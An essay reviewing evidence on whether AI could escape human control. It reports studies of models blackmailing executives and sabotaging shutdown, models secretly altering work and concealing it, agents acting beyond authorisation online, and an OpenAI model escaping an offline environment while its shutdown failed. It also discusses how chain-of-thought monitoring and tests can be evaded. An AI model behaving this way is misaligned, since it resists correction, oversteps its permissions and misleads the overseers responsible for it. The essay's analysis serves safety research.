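General-purpose language models have begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested several of them on ten tasks in a simulated humanoid body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that isn't a specialised robot controller, but controlling a robot is easier in a simulator than in a factory, where parts wear out and a fall can break the robot.

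Google DeepMind has tested specialised models on real production lines. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), it described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on about 40 of them, and somebody would have to sort those out. The errors also build up in longer jobs. If a repair took 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and any mistake ruined it, the robot would complete the repair

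0.96²⁰ ≈ 44%

of the time. A robot that could notice and correct its mistakes would do much better, so that ability may matter more than the success rate on a single movement.

Packing parts on a line that people designed, supply and maintain is a very small piece of an economy. To do without people, AI systems would need robots that could mine and refine metal, make chips, repair power lines and replace one another, including in situations nobody had planned for. Neither test involved anything like this. A more relevant test would measure how long a data centre and its power supply could run without anyone entering the site, and then let the robots fetch and make their own spare parts.

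The gap in physical work is therefore much larger than the gap in software, and it is currently one of the sceptics' best arguments against extinction in the next few years. The argument is weaker over several decades, or if a system, like Sable, keeps people alive until it can replace them.

### The International AI Safety Report, ten months later

Bengio and colleagues had most of these abilities in mind when they concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

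Two of these have clearly changed. The best models can now work through tasks about three times as long as they could in February, and AI agents have broken into real companies' systems without permission. There is less evidence of progress on the others.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the most thorough later study. Early that year, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a minimal one, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker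 at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

This refines Bengio and colleagues' conclusion. An agent that runs unnoticed for a while inside one company is out of that company's control, but humanity has lost nothing it can't get back. The agents were weakest at the skills they would need most in a conflict with people. Tests of ability can't settle whether they would ever seek such a conflict.

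METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It studied models from February and March, and Bengio and colleagues wrote earlier, so both assessments describe weaker systems than AI companies now use.

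## Evidence on how AI systems behave and whether they can be overseen

The agents that METR studied were too weak to sustain a large rogue deployment. Better agents might manage it, so it increasingly matters whether they would try and whether people would notice and stop them. Researchers have mostly investigated these questions by inventing situations in which a model could gain something by misbehaving. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had real incidents to study.

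### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the experiment behind most of the headlines about AI blackmail. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, although nobody had asked them to. The models almost never blackmailed anyone in a control version where nobody threatened to replace them and their assigned goal didn't conflict with the company's.

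In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade then tested newer models with clearer instructions. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to. Confusion seems to explain much of the first result but not all of the later one.

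The 96% blackmail rate shows that safety training had left a serious gap, and that models from competing companies had much the same one. It is not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its user, because the researchers had written the emails so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal.

### Dangerous aims or a familiar story

Worried researchers see the blackmail as an early sign of the behaviour they fear, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being replaced. Sceptics think the models were playing a role. The models had learned from an enormous number of human stories, many about treacherous machines, and an inbox with emails about an affair, a secret plan and a deadline resembles the start of such a story.

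Barnett and colleagues, who attribute such behaviour to "human drives", also object to judging models by how they respond to exotic or hostile prompts. They see no reason to expect that a superintelligence will operate among inputs chosen to make it fail. That is a fair objection to reading the rates literally, but ordinary use also produces strange situations if there is enough of it. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be ten bad failures a day without anyone trying to cause them.

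The best evidence for role-play comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the AI's name in a staged scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI wasn't called Claude. They think safety training had taught the model how a character named Claude behaves in conversation, but had rarely covered how it should behave when it had tools and a task. In an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned earlier about AIs, much of it probably from science fiction.

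To test this, they trained a model on documents about the constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. If the behaviour had come from a fixed desire to survive, this training probably wouldn't have removed most of it.

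One of the 2025 results is harder to explain as role-play. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was a test. If it had only been playing along with its testers, it should have blackmailed more often when it concluded that it was being tested. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may be wrong, and it could follow the pattern of a thriller while treating the events as real.

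Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the story and the incentive independently. In one test, the model could learn from a routine maintenance log that another system will take over its task. If the model has a lasting aim, it should still commit sabotage without the drama. In another test, researchers could keep the affair and the deadline but give the model nothing to gain. The 2025 control doesn't separate the explanations, because removing the threat also removed most of the plot.

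If the misbehaviour depended on the incentive across many unrelated settings, and came back after training on better stories, sceptics would find it hard to explain as role-play. If it depended instead on how dramatic the scenario was, worried researchers should stop citing blackmail as evidence of a drive to survive. They could still worry about an agent that plays a villain while it has access to a real inbox, but better training data would be a promising remedy.

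### Traits that nobody chose

The role-play explanation implies that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. Developers usually teach a model values by showing it examples of good answers, but many different values can fit the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about their intended values, then trained both on identical examples, and the models ended up with different values. They present this as a useful tool, since well-written documents also greatly reduced misbehaviour in staged tests. The result also means that a developer who checks only the examples can't tell what the model will learn from them.

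Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another, because companies often train a new model on answers written by an older one, its "teacher". Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced Gemini's blackmail in the 2025 scenario, which they call "highly contrived", largely to its teacher. For small sets of training prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't know which features of the remaining data carry it. Developers may therefore not be able to remove an unwanted trait just by deleting the bad examples.

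The extinction argument requires a model to have an aim that it keeps pursuing across many situations and despite resistance. None of this evidence, including blackmail in one scenario, shows that a model has such an aim. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may help researchers study how such aims could form. It introduces a way to measure which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. A developer could use these measurements to try to predict an unwanted trait before training, then check whether it appears.

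### How newer models behave

The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude version since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the 2025 blackmail test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Anthropic did not do this with later models, so their scores are more impressive.

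*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures by placing models in a fictional AI company whose staff had overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to sort the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs. In 11 of those, it secretly changed the work and let the team believe that the experiment had gone ahead. In the run described in most detail, it admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did.

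Those ten models' record is good, but 20 runs each can't rule out a fairly common problem. With the 95% interval that Lynch and colleagues use, a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to

1.96² ÷ (20 + 1.96²) ≈ 16%.

Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they deliberately searched for failures and developed this scenario mainly against two of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might fail just as often in a scenario tailored to it.

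Open disobedience was much more common than secret sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed an experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, but both told the team. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder conceal a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, then refused to falsify the board minutes. In a different run, it warned the investors after the founder told it to stop taking actions.

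With that warning, the system overruled the person in charge because it judged that person to be wrong. Many people would approve, but a more powerful system that did the same would be only as safe as its judgement. Developers have to train models to refuse to help with fraud without also training them to take over whenever they disapprove, and these results suggest they haven't yet managed this.

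### Whether better behaviour carries over

A company can train away a failure it has found, but it is harder to train a model to behave well in situations that nobody thought to test. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's first stage of training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the data from that stage couldn't have included it. The table shows how often the model misbehaved across three staged tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

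| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on thousands of correct examples made surprisingly little difference until the examples included the reasons. The last row is the most encouraging because its examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice in a chat, were quite unlike the tests. This training needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above, and it also produced better behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

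Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve scores on separate audits. It removed the known failure but left most of the others, so the developer lost a warning sign and gained little safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

AI systems can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had a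 public test, and without one the agents would have had no measure of success.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher sounded less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over well but the obvious kind doesn't. Lindsey describes what usually happens when a company trains a model for many purposes at once.

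A small set of advice conversations improved behaviour in quite different situations, which is evidence against MIRI's view that training will almost inevitably produce the wrong goals. There is also evidence against the opposite view, that companies will simply fix whatever they find, because some fixes hide a problem. People worried about extinction would have good reason to worry less if Kutasov's best methods kept working on new models, in tests that outsiders wrote after training had finished.

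### Good behaviour during a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes the drop to the model having become much better at recognising tests. Training on similar scenarios may have helped it do this. When Anthropic researchers weakened the internal activity that seemed to represent this recognition, some misbehaviour returned, though generally less than in earlier models.

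A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave worse when it isn't being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little apparent difference. There are too few runs to draw a firm conclusion, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

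Tests can also miss problems because they are too short. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Staff noticed because they were monitoring it. They suspended access, built new tests from what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Barnett and colleagues predict this cycle of finding and fixing problems.

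The cycle works as long as the failures are survivable. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it. Developers can't safely collect examples of these situations, so good behaviour has to carry over to them from situations where an attempt to go rogue would fail. This is why someone can be pleased with today's models and still afraid of later ones. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about the future.

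Researchers can partly check whether a model's behaviour in tests would carry over to real use. They can compare how it behaves when it seems to have little access and when it seems to have a lot, or before and after they suppress its recognition of tests. If its behaviour stayed the same, that would be evidence of safety, though weaker for a system that could recognise every test.

### Reading a model's reasoning

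Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitoring it has been one of the best ways for developers to catch misbehaviour, because it often shows explicitly what a model is about to do. But developers can accidentally make it less reliable for monitoring if they reward the model during training for how its reasoning looks.

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts instead of doing a task properly, and the penalty accidentally applies to the model's written reasoning as well. The model may learn to mention its shortcuts less often while taking just as many. If the share it leaves unmentioned rises from one in ten to one in three, someone who reads only the reasoning will miss more than three times as many shortcuts as before, and will think the training is going well because fewer appear.

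A company that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning could end up with a model whose reasoning looked clean but whose behaviour was no better. Training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving a sentence out of the reasoning is often easier than doing the work properly. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Critics complain that the theory of AI doom lets people interpret good behaviour as hidden bad behaviour. The developer in this example could distinguish the two by checking the finished work for shortcuts, without relying on the model's account of them. Monitors can also watch what an agent does to files and networks as well as what it writes. People who claim that a model is hiding something should be able to name an independent measurement that would reveal it.

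OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, said the company knew that a model's reasoning can misrepresent its motives and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Careful training won't solve the whole problem, because more capable models need to write less down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect the network's internal activity directly. If those methods could reliably identify misbehaviour that the written reasoning omitted, the loss of readable reasoning would matter less, but for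 now one of the main forms of oversight is weakening as models become more capable.

### Misbehaviour outside the laboratory

The sceptics' best explanation for the blackmail results is that the setting was artificial, but that doesn't explain incidents on real systems. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computers during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and an outside firm had connected them to the internet by mistake. In a separate test, the British AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

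Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes what happened to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The agents' behavior resembles that in the shutdown experiments more than the blackmail, because they went too far in trying to finish a job. Nobody had scripted a dramatic scenario for them, and Anthropic does not describe them as trying to survive or gain power.

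TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports two incidents involving OpenAI's agents besides the Hugging Face attack. One agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and another published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

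By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This strongly supports the claim that agents sometimes act beyond what people have authorised. It also shows that people can be slow to respond, since the Australian authorities learned of the June breach only in September. But nobody outside the company can turn this count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. OpenAI could make the evidence much more useful by publishing that number.

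### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026 an internal OpenAI model was working on a research question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

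KSL reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one with better alignment. This comes close to one of the checkable claims about harmful aims, that a developer will try to disable an expensive model because it sought power nobody had given it. Before such an event, people should settle disputes such as whether asking a chatbot for help counts as seeking power.

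Containment failed because the model reached the internet. Detection was quick, but stopping the model went badly. In August OpenAI had announced that staff would immediately pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. This run lasted about five times that long. The company then made a considerable sacrifice to correct the problem, which many sceptics of corporate promises would not have predicted.

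A sceptic can reasonably point out that nobody was hurt and that the company found and repaired the fault, as aircraft makers do after a near miss. A worried researcher can reply that this was an easy case, because the model was trying to answer a question and people only had to notice that an offline system had gone online. Even so, nobody stopped it for two and a half hours after the alert. A model trying to copy itself elsewhere could have used that time to do so.

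The episode would therefore be likely whether or not AI eventually escapes human control, so it should not change either person's view on that question much. It is better evidence about how OpenAI was running its safeguards in September, because a shutdown mechanism that fails the first time staff need it probably wasn't tested enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards that address several of these failures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. A separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it still depends on somebody giving the order. It is also a good sign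 that OpenAI let outsiders examine its internal systems, though in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities there, so the repairs were not complete when training resumed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal. These could usefully include independent drills, in which an outside team triggers false emergencies without warning and publishes how long the staff took to stop each run.

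Stopping a run quickly helps only if people can tell that something is wrong. *Returning to ARC* argues that even optimists about monitoring expect it to break down when people can no longer recognise harmful behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and many safeguards might fail at about the same time because they all depend on human judgement. Researchers could try to detect this point before it arrives by planting known flaws in complicated AI work, showing reviewers where to look, and measuring each year how many can see what is wrong.
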